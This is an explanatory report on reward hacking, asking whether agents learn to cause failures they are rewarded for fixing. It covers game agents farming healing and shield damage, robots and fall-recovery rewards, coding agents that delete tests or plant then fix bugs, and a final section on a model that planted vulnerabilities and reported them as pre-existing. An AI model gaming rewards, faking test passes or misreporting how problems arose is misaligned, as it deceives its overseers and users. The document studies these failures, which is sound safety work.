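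Some useful rewards depend on the agent's history, so no potential based only on the current state can reproduce them. Examples include bonuses for visiting places the agent has rarely seen and bonuses for reaching situations it predicts badly, though the second kind can keep the agent watching a screen of random images. Researchers call such bonuses *intrinsic motivation*. Forbes and colleagues give the agent the bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, then deduct their total, adjusted for discounting. They prove that this leaves the best policies unchanged as long as each bonus does not depend on what the agent does later. In tests on two small simulated tasks, the method prevented agents from settling on a suboptimal policy and in some cases sped up training.

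The same method would work on the reward for clearing messes. Without discounting, a robot that stages 100 spills in its shift earns 1,000 points for cleaning and loses 400 for effort. At the end it also loses the 1,000 points, which leaves it with −400. With discounting, the deduction has to be larger than the original reward to cancel it, because it comes later. At γ = 0.99, the robot must lose about 7.5 points for every point it received 200 steps before the end. The final deduction can become enormous in long episodes, and Forbes and colleagues note that it may temporarily teach an agent that everything near the end of an episode is bad. They reduce the problem by subtracting the average bonus from each bonus.

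They also see an advantage in deducting the bonus so late. The bonus encourages the agent to explore during the long time it takes to discover that the bonus is worthless overall. For a repair reward, the same delay could be harmful, because the robot might go on tipping bins for much of its training. The guarantee applies to an agent that has converged on an optimal policy, and a real agent may never do so. Forbes and colleagues also describe a more general version in which the designer can take each payment back earlier. The designer would have to choose the delay carefully, because a payment taken back at once has no effect.

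All these methods preserve the best policies of the original task, whatever they are. If the original reward gives 10 points for every mess cleared and nothing for a room that stays clean, the best policy is already to tip the bin and clear up the mess, and potential-based shaping will preserve that policy.

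## What have agents in games and simulated worlds done?

The robot with the bin is hypothetical, but researchers have trained real agents on rewards with the same fault. Most of the detailed evidence comes from games, where researchers can count every injury and victory and retrain the agent with one reward removed. The example closest to a staged failure is from *Pokémon Red*, a role-playing game in which the player collects creatures and has them fight.

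### Healing in Pokémon Red

The player starts with one creature, a Bulbasaur, a Charmander or a Squirtle, and walks from town to town fighting wild Pokémon and rival trainers. A Pokémon that loses all its health faints. If the whole party faints, the player "blacks out" and returns to an earlier place of safety. Healing is free at Poké Centers, and the player's mother also heals the party at home in Pallet Town. Early in the game the player has to beat a trainer called Brock, cross a cave called Mt. Moon and reach Cerulean City, where the player can fight a stronger trainer, Misty.

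Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026), in *PokeRL*, credit Pleines and colleagues with the first comprehensive reinforcement learning agent for this game, in 2025. A human player needs about 16,000 steps to reach Cerulean City, so the researchers rewarded many smaller achievements along the way. The agent earned 2 points for each completed event in the story and 0.005 for each new square of the map. It also earned points for healing:

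heal reward = 2.5 × (health regained ÷ maximum health), summed over the party

Healing a Pokémon from zero to full health earned the agent 2.5 points, more than a story event and as much as visiting 500 new squares. The agent lost no points when its Pokémon were hurt. This is the scheme described in the previous section, which rewards gains in a potential function (here, health) without penalizing losses.

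The agent that started with Bulbasaur beat Brock and reached Mt. Moon in about 95% of its games, but it never reached Cerulean City. The researchers found that it kept fighting Zubats, the wild bats in the Mt. Moon cave. Bulbasaur's move Leech Seed drains health from the opponent and gives it to Bulbasaur, and Zubat's move Leech Life does the reverse. Both kept regaining health, so the fights were almost endless, and the agent earned a reward each time Bulbasaur recovered. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a Poké Center and earned another reward for healing it there.

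If the Zubat takes 5% of Bulbasaur's health each round and Leech Seed restores it, Bulbasaur is no better off, but the agent gains 0.125 points per round. After 16 rounds, it has earned as much as it would from a story event. The real agent healed about 399 times per game and completed about 30 story events, which were worth at most 61 points in total. Healing therefore earned it more than the events did if the average heal restored more than about 6% of a Pokémon's health.

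Delay made the story even less attractive, because the researchers used a discount factor of 0.997, at which an event 1,000 steps away is worth only about 0.1 points now. An agent could earn that much immediately by regaining 4% of one Pokémon's health. Discounting also affected an agent's choice of first Pokémon when the researchers let it choose. It consistently picked Charmander, because reaching Charmander took one fewer action and so brought the first reward sooner, even though Squirtle is the best choice against Brock.

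### What happened without the healing reward

The researchers also trained agents without the heal reward, keeping the other rewards. The standard agent started with Squirtle. The figures below are averages over each agent's games.

| First Pokémon | Heal reward | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Heals per game | Blackouts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulbasaur | Yes | 95% | 0% | 399 | 7.8 |
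| Bulbasaur | No | 97% | 26% | 9 | 10.0 |
| Charmander | Yes | 69% | 53% | 26 | 6.0 |
| Charmander | No | 94% | 88% | 3 | 8.5 |
| Squirtle | Yes | 99% | 85% | 13 | 9.1 |
| Squirtle | No | 99% | 91% | 1.5 | 9.7 |

For Bulbasaur, the fall from 399 heals to 9 is far too large to be chance, even though the number of heals varied a lot between training runs. The effect on progress is less certain, because results for reaching Cerulean City were erratic, and 26% is still low compared with the other two starters. Bulbasaur is a weak choice for crossing Mt. Moon anyway, because it learns its main attacking move late and can use it only ten times before it needs to recover. The heal reward probably made an agent that was already struggling stop trying to get through.

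Agents that started with Charmander found a different exploit. In at least one of the five training runs, the agent fought wild Pokémon near Pallet Town and went home to its mother to be healed. The same thing happened in two other experiments, one where the agent chose its own starter and one that gave it a form of memory. An agent that stays near home never meets Brock, so one such run in five limits the average success rate against him to 80%. The three experiments averaged 69%, 79% and 76%.

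Squirtle agents mostly avoided both exploits under the same reward function. They had no Leech Seed, which explains why they did not use the Bulbasaur agent's exploit, but they could have gone home to be healed as the Charmander agents did. A designer who tested the reward only with Squirtle might have concluded that it was safe.

The heal reward was useful to Squirtle agents. Without it, they stopped visiting Poké Centers, so after a blackout they had to walk all the way back from Pallet Town. They reached Cerulean City slightly more often, but beat Misty in only 7% of games, compared with 27% with the reward.

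### Did the agent cause the damage?

The second condition for a staged failure clearly holds, because the agent earned reward for recovering health. The first is harder to judge, because the agent never attacks its own Pokémon. The Zubats do the damage, and anyone who walks through Mt. Moon will meet some.

A Zubat can bite only while the fight continues, so the agent can stop the bites, whereas the robot that mops up under a dripping tap can't stop the drips. The agent could end the fight by winning or running away, and agents in these experiments often did run from wild Pokémon. The first few bites are a normal part of crossing the cave, but the agent causes most of the later ones by prolonging the fight.

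The ablation is evidence, though not conclusive, against the explanation that the agent was just bad at fighting Zubats and that its weak attacks made the fights long. The researchers counted heals, not injuries, so an agent with no reward for healing might have taken just as much damage and left it untreated. This seems to have happened to some extent, since Bulbasaur agents blacked out more often without the reward. But an agent needs a steady supply of injuries to heal 399 times in a game, and one that healed nine times and blacked out ten times could not have absorbed that many unless each was very small.

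The exploit near Pallet Town is a purer example in one respect, because the agent went looking for fights close to home and then walked back to be healed. However, fights also raise Pokémon's levels, which earned the agent a separate reward. It might have fought mainly for that reward, with the healing reward as a bonus. The ablation doesn't show which reward drove the behavior, because the published figures don't separate fights near Pallet Town from fights elsewhere.

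The Bulbasaur agent therefore nearly meets all three conditions. It prolonged a harmful situation it could have ended, it earned reward for each recovery, and the recoveries almost disappeared without that reward. Comparing the damage it took with and without the heal reward would make the case much stronger.

### How later work on the game handles loops

Mudireddy and Patibandla trained agents on three short tasks from the start of the game: leaving the house, finding tall grass and winning the first battle against a rival. Their early agents also moved in loops, and some paced between two squares because they earned a small reward for every movement.

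Mudireddy and Patibandla's remedy is to penalise repetition. An agent loses points when it visits the same square more than three times, and more points after five visits. A second check detects repeated patterns in its last 20 actions, and a third detects returns to roughly the same place. The penalties are small, between 0.02 and 0.2 points, because larger ones made training collapse. In samples of 1,000 episodes, the share that they classed as loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7%.

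That figure probably overstates the improvement a little. An episode counted as a loop if the agent visited one square more than ten times or set off the pattern detector more than 20 times. The agent had been trained to avoid both, so it could have learned longer or less regular loops that the detectors miss. There is other evidence of improvement, though. After Mudireddy and Patibandla penalised repeated button presses and removed two menu buttons, movements rose from 27.2% to 68.2% of the agent's actions.

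None of this tests a remedy for the healing exploit, because the *PokeRL* agents earn no reward for healing. The same penalties would probably work badly in Mt. Moon, because they discourage repetition in general and leave the faulty reward unchanged. A long, legitimate battle also keeps the player on one square pressing the same few buttons, so the agent would lose points for that too. Regaining a tenth of a Pokémon's health would still earn it 0.25 points, more than any single penalty would take away.

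### Enemy shields in StarCraft II

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced a set of small battles in the strategy game *StarCraft II*, in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side. Some units have a shield that absorbs damage before their health falls. By default, the agents earn reward for the damage they do, for each enemy they kill and for winning. A sparse option gives only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but the paper encourages researchers to use the default so that their results are comparable. A fault in the default reward could therefore affect many studies.

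Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, describes such a fault in the collection by Dharna and colleagues. Damage to shields counted as damage, and the shields of the Protoss, one of the game's three races, grow back. The agents had chances to kill Protoss units but let their shields recover and then attacked again.

For this to work, the agents had to stop attacking for a while. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses the same battles, explains that a shield starts to grow back only after a certain time without combat. Suppose an enemy has 50 points of shield and 100 of health, and the agents earn one point of reward for each point of damage. Killing it outright earns 150 points, plus the bonus for a kill. If the agents instead destroy the shield and retreat until it grows back, they earn 50 points each time. After three rounds they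 have earned 150 points, and the enemy is still at full health.

On one map, agents seem to have given up victories to collect points from shields, although in principle agents could do this for most of a battle and still win just before time runs out. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that agents on that map gained by keeping shielded enemies alive, and that their average reward rose while their win rate fell. This is useful support for Samvelyan's recollection because it comes from a different team and includes the win rate, which measures what the designers wanted.

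Shields grow back by themselves, so these agents only let a problem return. The enemy was also no stronger after recovering than at the start of the battle. The Bulbasaur agent, by contrast, exposed its own Pokémon to avoidable injuries. Rewarding only wins would remove the incentive to wait for shields to grow back, although agents might then learn much more slowly.

### Boats that never finish the race

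The best-known looping agent played *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game in which the player also scores points by hitting targets along the course. In 2016, Amodei and Clark trained the agent to maximize its score, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race, as Dharna and colleagues recount. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

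The targets reappear on their own, so this agent did not cause the condition that earned it reward. It was not repairing anything either, because a target is only a chance to score.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a much simpler version in which the agent does have to undo its own progress. The track is a ring of eight squares around a wall, and four of the squares carry arrows that point clockwise. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the direction of the arrow, and loses 1 point per step. An episode lasts 100 steps. Leike and colleagues measure success separately, as clockwise minus anticlockwise movement, and the agent never sees this measure.

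A full lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4 points. An agent that steps onto an arrow and back off uses two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point. Both average half a point per step, or 50 points per episode, so going back and forth exactly breaks even with the best alternative.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms on the task, each with 20 different random starts, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms earned high rewards by going back and forth instead of completing laps. The two behaviours earn the same reward, so the agents probably settled on going back and forth because a two-step loop is easier to discover than an eight-step lap. Checking that an exploit earns no more than the intended behaviour may therefore not be enough to prevent it.

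More recent work confirms that the arrow reward is responsible. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses the same boat race to study how trained networks can be altered. The researchers needed ten well-behaved agents to start from, so they trained them on the hidden measure of success, explaining that an agent trained on the arrow reward "discovers the exploit by itself". This shows that agents race properly on the same track when they are rewarded for progress, though it is not quite an ablation because the arrow reward was replaced, not simply removed.

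Leike and colleagues note that the arrow reward is not potential-based, because the agent keeps its 3 points when it leaves the square. Like the bicycle that rode in circles, the boat only undoes its own progress, so it is a poor example of a staged failure.

Another task in the same set uses a stock measure. The agent has to water tomato plants, each of which has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, and it earns reward at every step for the number of plants that look watered. This gives the agent no reason to create work for itself. But the room also contains a bucket, and when the agent puts it over its head, every plant looks watered. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket.

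### Other cases that come close

Krakovna and colleagues have kept adding to their list of reward hacking examples. No entry in a later copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, clearly meets all three conditions for a staged failure, but several meet one or two.

In the arcade game *Q\*bert*, an agent learned to lure an enemy into following it off a cliff. The agent lost a life in the fall, and the points for killing the enemy earned it an extra one, so it could repeat the trick indefinitely. The agent caused its own loss and then made up for it, but it was rewarded for killing the enemy, not for regaining the life. It would have jumped even if the extra life had come from somewhere else.

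A simulated footballer facing a goalkeeper kicked the ball out of play. The goalkeeper had to leave the goal to throw it back in, which gave the player a clear shot. Here too the agent created a setback on purpose, but it was rewarded for the goal that followed, not for getting the ball back. In an entry about a game of simulated evolution, creatures could gain energy by suffocating themselves. They gained from the harm itself, with no recovery involved, and the programmer removed the strategy as a flaw in the game's rules.

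Other entries describe agents that collected the same reward repeatedly. In *Elevator Action*, an agent stayed on the first floor and killed the first enemy over and over. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent found a way to make a key reappear so that it could collect it again. The second agent created its own opportunity for reward, but it did not cause damage and then repair it. In a simulated world from 1994, one species lived mostly by mating and eating its own children. This is similar in that the animals produced their own food supply, but evolution had selected them for survival, and no designer had rewarded them for solving a problem.

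Dharna and colleagues' collection contains 26 anecdotes. After the StarCraft shields, the nearest cases are a system in which an agent that set difficulties for two others appeared to favour one of them, and an agent that played the dungeon game *NetHack*. The *NetHack* agent's task was to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. It was credited with success in 40% of games, far more often than earlier agents. The researchers found that it stayed on the first level, hunted a monster called a yellow mold and ate it. This made the agent hallucinate, and other monsters' appearances changed at random. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it.

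This agent deliberately put itself in a bad condition, as a staged failure requires, but it earned nothing for recovering. It needed the hallucination to last long enough to fake the result. Another agent in the collection, an earlier *Pokémon Red* player, earned reward for seeing unfamiliar screens, so it stayed in its home town watching animated flowers and water. This gave it endless reward, but it neither caused nor repaired any problem.

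The table applies the three conditions to the main cases. Where a case fails the second condition, the third does not arise.

| Case | Did the agent cause the problem? | Did the repair earn reward? | Does the behaviour fade without that reward? | Closest description | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pokémon Red*: fights with Zubats | Mostly, by prolonging fights | Yes | Probably: heals fell from 399 to 9 per game | Near to a staged failure | Good: an ablation, but no count of damage |
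| *Pokémon Red*: fights near Pallet Town | Probably, by seeking fights | Yes | Unclear: fights also earned reward for levels | Possible staged failure | Moderate: at least one run in five in three experiments |
| StarCraft II shields | No, the shields grew back by themselves | Yes, for each new round of damage | Probably: winning alone would earn nothing for waiting | Letting a problem return | Moderate: a designer's account and a report from another team |
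| Boat-race gridworld | Only by undoing its own progress | Yes, for each return to the arrow | Yes: agents trained on real progress behaved well | Undoing one's own progress | Strong: many runs, two algorithms and later confirmation |
| *CoastRunners* | No, the targets reappeared | No, there was nothing to repair | Does not arise | Collecting a reward that returns | Good: the researchers' own report |
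| Tomato watering | No | No, the reward was for plants that looked watered | Does not arise | Faking the result | Strong: many runs and two algorithms |
| *Q\*bert* cliff | Yes, it gave up a life | No, the reward was for the enemy's death | Does not arise | Accepting a loss in order to score | Limited: a short summary in a list |
| *NetHack* hallucination | Yes, it ate the mold | No, the reward was for seeming to find the Oracle | Does not arise | Faking the result | Good: the researchers inspected its games |

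## Do robots rewarded for recovering from falls learn to fall?

Legged robots fall often, and someone usually has to pick them up. He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, cite figures from the DARPA Robotics Challenge, where robots fell in 26 of 46 trials and 25 of those falls required human help. Engineers therefore train robots to get up by themselves. A reward for getting up is a corrective reward, and a robot that earned it every time it got up might collect more reward by falling on purpose.

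Suppose a robot earns 1 point per second for walking and 10 points each time it stands up after a fall. If falling and getting up take 8 seconds, a robot that keeps falling earns 1.25 points per second, which is more than it earns by walking. If it learns to get up faster and the cycle takes 5 seconds, it earns 2 points per second by falling.

There seems to be no published case of a robot learning to fall in order to be rewarded for getting up. None of the fall-recovery papers below reports one, and neither Krakovna and colleagues' list nor Dharna and colleagues' collection contains a clear example. A wider search might find one, particularly in robot soccer or in work that trains a single policy both to walk and to get up. Researchers may also correct a faulty reward without writing about it.

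Some robots fall deliberately because their designers want them to. *Robot Crash Course* (2025) describes a controller that softens a robot's fall and brings it to rest in a pose designed by an artist, which could be useful for stunts and slapstick. Because falling well is the task, the robot isn't creating a problem in order to be rewarded for solving it.

### How HumanUP trains a robot to get up

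With a method called HumanUP, He and colleagues train the Unitree G1, a medium-sized humanoid robot, to roll from its front onto its back and to stand up from its back. Training has two stages, both in simulation.

In the first stage, the robot searches for any motion that gets it standing. It normally starts in the same lying pose, with a simplified body shape and only weak penalties for fast or forceful movement. It learns to stand up in less than a second, which is too violent for a real robot. The second stage slows this motion to 8 seconds and trains another policy to follow it on varied ground, with much stronger penalties.

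The second stage also varies the starting pose. To collect poses, the researchers gave a simulated robot random joint positions, dropped it from half a metre and let it settle for 10 seconds. They gathered 20,000 face-up and 20,000 face-down poses, and used half of each for training and the rest for testing. When they trained everything in a single stage, the robot did not learn to get up.

In tests on concrete, brick, stone tiles, muddy grass, a grassy slope and snow, the real robot stood up in 78.3% of attempts, compared with 41.7% under the manufacturer's controller. It successfully rolled over in 98.3% of attempts, a movement the manufacturer's controller cannot perform.

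A robot that starts on the ground can practise getting up without falling first. This weakens the incentive to fall but doesn't remove it, because the robot could stand up, fall and stand up again before the episode ends. In the first stage, He and colleagues also start some episodes with the robot standing, to speed up learning. In those episodes the robot only has to stay on its feet, and whether it would gain by falling depends on the reward.

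### Does the reward score standing or rising?

These are the main rewards for getting up in the first stage, where h is a height in metres:

| What earns the reward | Points per step |
|---|---|
| Height of the trunk | 5 × (eʰ − 1) |
| Height of the head | 5 × (eʰ − 1) |
| Feet low and touching the ground | 2.5 |
| Upright trunk | About 0.7 when fully upright |
| Trunk higher than on the previous step | 1 |
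| More force on the feet than on the previous step | 1 |

The first four rewards are standard measures. The two height rewards give the robot about 18 points per step when its head is 1.24 metres up and its trunk 0.8 metres, but only about 1 when it lies on the ground with both at 0.1 metres. A fall therefore loses the robot around 17 points for every step it spends on the ground. The last two rewards add at most 2 points per step while it gets up, so it has no reason to fall.

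However, those last two rewards share the bicycle reward's fault of rewarding gains and ignoring losses. The robot gets a full point for rising by even a millimetre. It could stand almost upright, rise a millimetre on each of nine steps, sink nine millimetres on the tenth and begin again. This would earn it an average of 0.9 points per step for rising and lose it only about 0.13 for the reduced height, before any penalties for movement. The reward therefore encourages bobbing up and down, though not falling.

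He and colleagues do not report bobbing. They do warn that their reward leaves a lot unspecified and may lead to reward hacking, such as a robot raising its hands unnaturally for balance. When they tested a method from computer animation for comparison, the robot kept jumping after it had stood up. They describe this as a result of ignoring limits on force and speed, and don't link it to a reward for rising.

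The second stage drops both rewards for rising. The robot earns points mainly for matching the slowed-down motion at each moment, so it loses points if it falls and stops matching. It would bob only if the motion from the first stage already contained bobbing.

Designers add rewards for rising because rewarding only the final posture often gives the robot too little feedback. *Learning to Recover* (2025), a paper on robots with both wheels and legs, notes that this lack of feedback lowers the robot's success rate.

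*Learning Arm-Assisted Fall Damage Reduction and Recovery for Legged Mobile Manipulators* (2023) uses a stricter reward to train a four-legged robot that has an arm. The motors are off at the start of each episode, so the robot can't control how the fall begins. Once they are on, the robot loses points for hard impacts and earns the reward for standing only during the last two seconds of the episode. Falling again would bring another impact penalty and might leave the robot on the ground during those two seconds.

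Penalties for impact and effort raise p and c in the break-even condition, but they deter falling only if they are large enough. HumanUP keeps effort penalties weak in its first stage so that the robot can discover a motion at all. In that stage, the height reward makes falling unprofitable.

### Ending the episode at a fall

*Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwangbo and Hutter, 2019) uses four policies to control ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. One policy turns the robot upright, another makes it stand and a third makes it walk. The fourth, the selector, selects which of the other three is in control. The walking policy comes from *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), which had already trained a recovery policy and tested it on a real robot.

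As in HumanUP, the designers impose the falls. The policy that turns the ANYmal robot upright starts after they drop the robot from half a metre with random joint positions. It loses points for being tilted, hard impacts and forceful movement. In tests, the real robot fell more than 100 times and failed to recover only three times.

The walking policy's training episodes end when the robot falls, so the robot can't earn anything by getting up again, and it loses whatever it would have earned in the rest of the episode. This discourages falling only if the robot would have gained points overall by continuing. If it instead lost 1 point per step, it would lose 10 points by falling after 10 steps and 400 by walking for 400, so it would score best by falling as soon as possible.

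Lee and colleagues warn that agents can often earn more reward by ending an episode than by exploring, unless the designer limits how large the penalties can get. They score errors in speed with a function that gives 0.25 points for a perfect match and approaches zero as the error grows, so on this measure the robot never loses points by staying on its feet. A robot that fell to escape penalties would be falling on purpose, but this would not be a staged failure because the robot would earn no reward for recovering.

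The selector controls both walking and getting up, and its episodes continue after a fall, so it has the best opportunity of the policies to fall on purpose. But its reward function only scores how the robot is doing at each step. The robot loses points for being tilted, for having its body less than 35 centimetres off the ground and for using power, and it scores highest when it moves at the target speed. Getting up stops some of these losses but earns no bonus, so a fall can only lower the total.

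### Could a robot gain from a rescue?

A real robot can break when it falls, so some researchers train it with a second controller that steps in before it does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) pairs a learner policy, which practises the task, with a recovery policy. The recovery policy takes over if the robot's height is wrong, it tilts more than about 15 degrees, or it moves sideways or rolls too fast. It hands control back when a simplified model of the robot predicts that the learner policy will keep the robot out of danger for a short time.

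In simulation, the recovery policy is rewarded for keeping the robot still and at the right height. The researchers train it first and then stop its training, so it can't learn to create emergencies for itself. On the real robot, they replace it with a conventional controller tuned in simulation. The learner is the policy that might benefit from causing emergencies.

During a takeover, the learner still receives the task reward for whatever the robot does, minus 1 point per step. It gains from a takeover only if the recovery policy earns over 1 point more per step than the learner would have. In one task, the robot balances on two legs and should keep its body 45 centimetres above the ground, the same height the recovery policy aims for. But a robot that is 10 centimetres too high or too low loses only 0.01 points per step, so better height control cannot make up for the penalty. A takeover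 could still be worthwhile when the learner is about to fall, which is what the recovery policy is for.

In *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, Yang (2022) reports how often the recovery policy took over on the real robot. Its share of steps dropped from 20% to nearly zero as the robot learned to walk efficiently, and from 82.5% to 67.5% in the two-leg task. Yang takes the still-high share in the two-leg task as a sign that it is much harder. If the learner were benefiting from takeovers, the recovery policy's share should have grown with practice. Yang and colleagues vary how far ahead the model predicts and how easily the recovery policy takes over, but they report no comparison without the penalty, so their results don't establish whether it was needed.

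*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes the choice more generally. Its "shield" is a program that replaces an agent's unsafe actions with safe ones. The designer can either punish the agent for the unsafe action or give it the reward that the safe action earned. If the agent gets the safe action's reward, it has no reason to stop attempting unsafe actions. If the shield's actions also earn more than the agent's own, the agent has a reason to attempt unsafe actions more often.

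A third option is to give the learner no task reward while a recovery policy is in control, so that each rescue leaves it less time to earn reward. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated robots. One of them, the four-legged Ant, has a recovery policy that succeeds only 70% to 91% of the time. With two earlier methods that use this policy, Ant fell more than 50,000 times on average during training, compared with about 37,600 times with no recovery policy.

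The falls brought the robot no reward, and both methods ended with very low scores, though to someone watching, the robot might seem to seek out falls. Daneshmand and colleagues explain that it relied on a poor recovery policy and never learned to stay out of danger. One of the two methods was their adaptation of Yang and colleagues' approach, with a 1-point penalty for each step of recovery. A penalty can therefore remove the incentive to fall without teaching the robot to stay upright. Daneshmand and colleagues' own method also trains the learner to imitate the recovery policy, but only when the recovery succeeds. It reduced the average to 866 falls.

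### Undoing the task on purpose

A robot that practises a task usually needs someone to put everything back before the next attempt. *Reset-free training* gives this job to the robot. In the simplest version, the robot returns to its starting point, as Yang's does by walking back after each episode. In a more ambitious version, a second policy, called a reset policy, learns to undo what the first has done. Daneshmand and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Eysenbach and colleagues in which the robot learns both policies together, and the reset policy takes over when it predicts that the robot is about to reach a state from which it could not return.

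A robot arm might have one policy that puts a peg into a hole and another that takes it out. The arm looks like the robot that keeps tipping its bin, but the designers want the peg to come out to give the first policy more practice. Each policy earns reward only for its own half of the cycle, and a fixed schedule decides when they swap, so the first policy can't pull the peg out to earn its reward again. If a single policy earned both rewards and could choose what to do, it would be rewarded for moving the peg in and out forever.

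Separate rewards are enough only if each turn counts as a separate episode. If the first policy's reward accumulated across turns, and each turn ended as soon as the peg was in or out, that policy could earn more by leaving the peg loose so that the second policy removed it sooner.

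## What have coding agents been seen to do?

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs software over many steps. It could create a problem and then fix it more easily than any robot could, because it can break a program by changing one character and repair it by changing the character back. Whether it would benefit from this depends on what it is rewarded for, and the usual reward gives it no incentive to do so.

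### What the usual reward counts

*Coding or Cheating?* describes how developers build most training tasks for coding agents. They search public software projects for a bug that somebody reported and later fixed, then reset the project to a version saved before the fix. The agent gets that version and a description of the bug, but not the tests, which fail on the old version and pass once the bug is gone. When the agent finishes, a program runs these hidden tests on the resulting code, and the agent earns its reward if they pass.

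The reward here is measured once, from the state of the code at the end, so an agent that has fixed the original bug earns nothing extra by adding a second one and removing it. If it forgets to remove the second bug, it may fail a test.

Agents do cheat on such tasks, but in other ways. *Coding or Cheating?* lists some known methods for making unfinished work look finished: changing or deleting tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and quitting early while signalling success.

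*CyberChainBench* (2026) scores repairs similarly. Its tasks concern smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. A patch earns 1 point if the original attack now fails and every past legitimate transaction still works, and 0 otherwise. The second check is necessary because a contract that refused all transactions would also stop the attack. An agent that opened a new security hole in the contract and then closed it would still get 1 point.

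The designers had more trouble with a task in which the agent writes the attack. An earlier version gave an agent 0.3 points if its code compiled, meaning it could be translated into a form the computer can run. Agents collected these points by submitting empty contracts. The designers now score an attack only on how much money it extracts compared with a reference attack. This case shows that coding agents find and exploit bonuses for partial progress, but it was not a staged failure, because an empty contract breaks and repairs nothing.

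### When repairs earn the reward

An agent rewarded for the number of repairs it makes has an incentive to plant bugs. The table lists some ways an agent could create its own work under such rewards, but these examples are hypothetical rather than observed.

| What earns credit | How the agent could create the work |
|---|---|
| Each test that failed on the last run and passes now | Break working code, run the tests, restore the code |
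| Each bug report closed | Add a bug, report it and fix it |
| Each vulnerability found | Add a vulnerability, then report it |
| Each incident resolved | Disrupt a running service, then restore it |

Suppose a project has 20 tests, two of which fail, each because of a different bug. The agent can take up to 40 steps. It earns 10 points if every test passes at the end and 1 point each time a test goes from failing to passing, and it loses 0.1 points for every step. An honest agent fixes both bugs in 20 steps and stops, so it earns 10 + 2 − 2 = 10 points.

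A second agent also fixes both bugs. It then changes one line in a function that five tests depend on, runs the tests, changes the line back and runs the tests again. This takes four steps and earns 5 − 0.4 = 4.6 points. The agent repeats the cycle five times in its remaining 20 steps, which earns another 23 points. It finishes with 33 points and the same final code as the honest agent.

A larger prize for the finished project would not discourage the agent from repeatedly breaking and restoring code, because it gets the prize either way. The prize would matter if the agent might fail to restore the code, but in software that risk is small. Git, which most projects use to track changes, saves snapshots of the whole project, so an agent can usually bring back a working version with a single command. The agent can also choose how much to break. Breaking and restoring a line that all 20 tests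 depend on would earn it 20 points per cycle for the same four steps.

As with the bicycle, the trouble comes from rewarding each step forward. If the designer compared the final test results with those at the start of the task, instead of comparing each run with the one before, the bonus could never exceed 2 points.

An agent that introduces a bug by mistake and then fixes it is not staging a failure, even if it earns a reward for the repair. But if every repair earned a reward, an agent that wrote careless first drafts and then corrected them would earn more than one that got the code right first time. Training would therefore favour carelessness, though each bug would still look like an accident. Only an ablation that removed the reward for repairs could show that it caused the extra bugs.

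### A bonus for improving on the first answer

The same problem can arise when a model gets two attempts at a question so that it learns to correct its mistakes. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for the two answers, each 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A designer who wants to encourage corrections might add a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where α sets its size. The total is then

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂

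If α is greater than 1, a right first answer lowers the total. At α = 2, two right answers earn 2 points, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3. A model that knows the answer would earn the most by staging a failure on its first answer. The bonus looks like potential-based shaping, but it leaves out the step from no answer to the first answer. Adding αr₁ for that step would make the total r₁ + (1 + α)r₂, and a right first answer would always raise the total.

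Kumar and colleagues (2024) use a bonus of this kind, with α ideally above 1, in SCoRe, a method for teaching language models to correct themselves. Before introducing the bonus, they train the model to improve its second answers and penalise it when its first answers move away from those it gave before training. They added the penalty because models tended to learn to give their best answer first and then repeat it. It should also make deliberate mistakes less likely, though that was not its purpose, because the model starts the next stage already giving proper first answers. On mathematics problems, first answers were more accurate after training than before, so the bonus does not seem to have taught the model to get them wrong on purpose. If training credits the first answer only with r₁, and not with the later bonus, the model gains nothing by getting it wrong, whatever the value of α.

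### Vulnerabilities that a model planted and reported

Anthropic describes a much closer case in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to a limited group of users. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and behaviour.) Anthropic's staff used earlier versions of the model in their own work, and an automated system searched the records for bad behaviour. When asked to find vulnerabilities in a piece of software, these versions occasionally added some and presented them as if they had already been there. They did this in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, and Anthropic never saw the model try to make such changes in actual software.

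Unlike in most of the other cases, the model created the problem itself. It then reported the problem instead of repairing it, but if it were rewarded for finding vulnerabilities, the report would be enough to earn the reward. The report was false only about how the vulnerability got there, so a checker who examined the code would find a real vulnerability exactly where the model said it was. The inspector of the dirt-carrying robot has the same difficulty.

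It is not clear that the model did this for a reward. Anthropic mentions no reward for reporting vulnerabilities, and these versions were doing ordinary work when the monitoring system caught them. They may have learned the habit in training, if some task gave credit for each vulnerability found. Or they may have found nothing and made something up to satisfy the user. The second explanation fits Anthropic's review of several hundred thousand training transcripts, which another model summarised. In some of these, Mythos Preview made up missing input data or cited sources it had not consulted, though Anthropic does not list planted vulnerabilities among the findings. The only way to distinguish the two explanations would be to remove any credit for finding vulnerabilities from training and see whether the habit remains.

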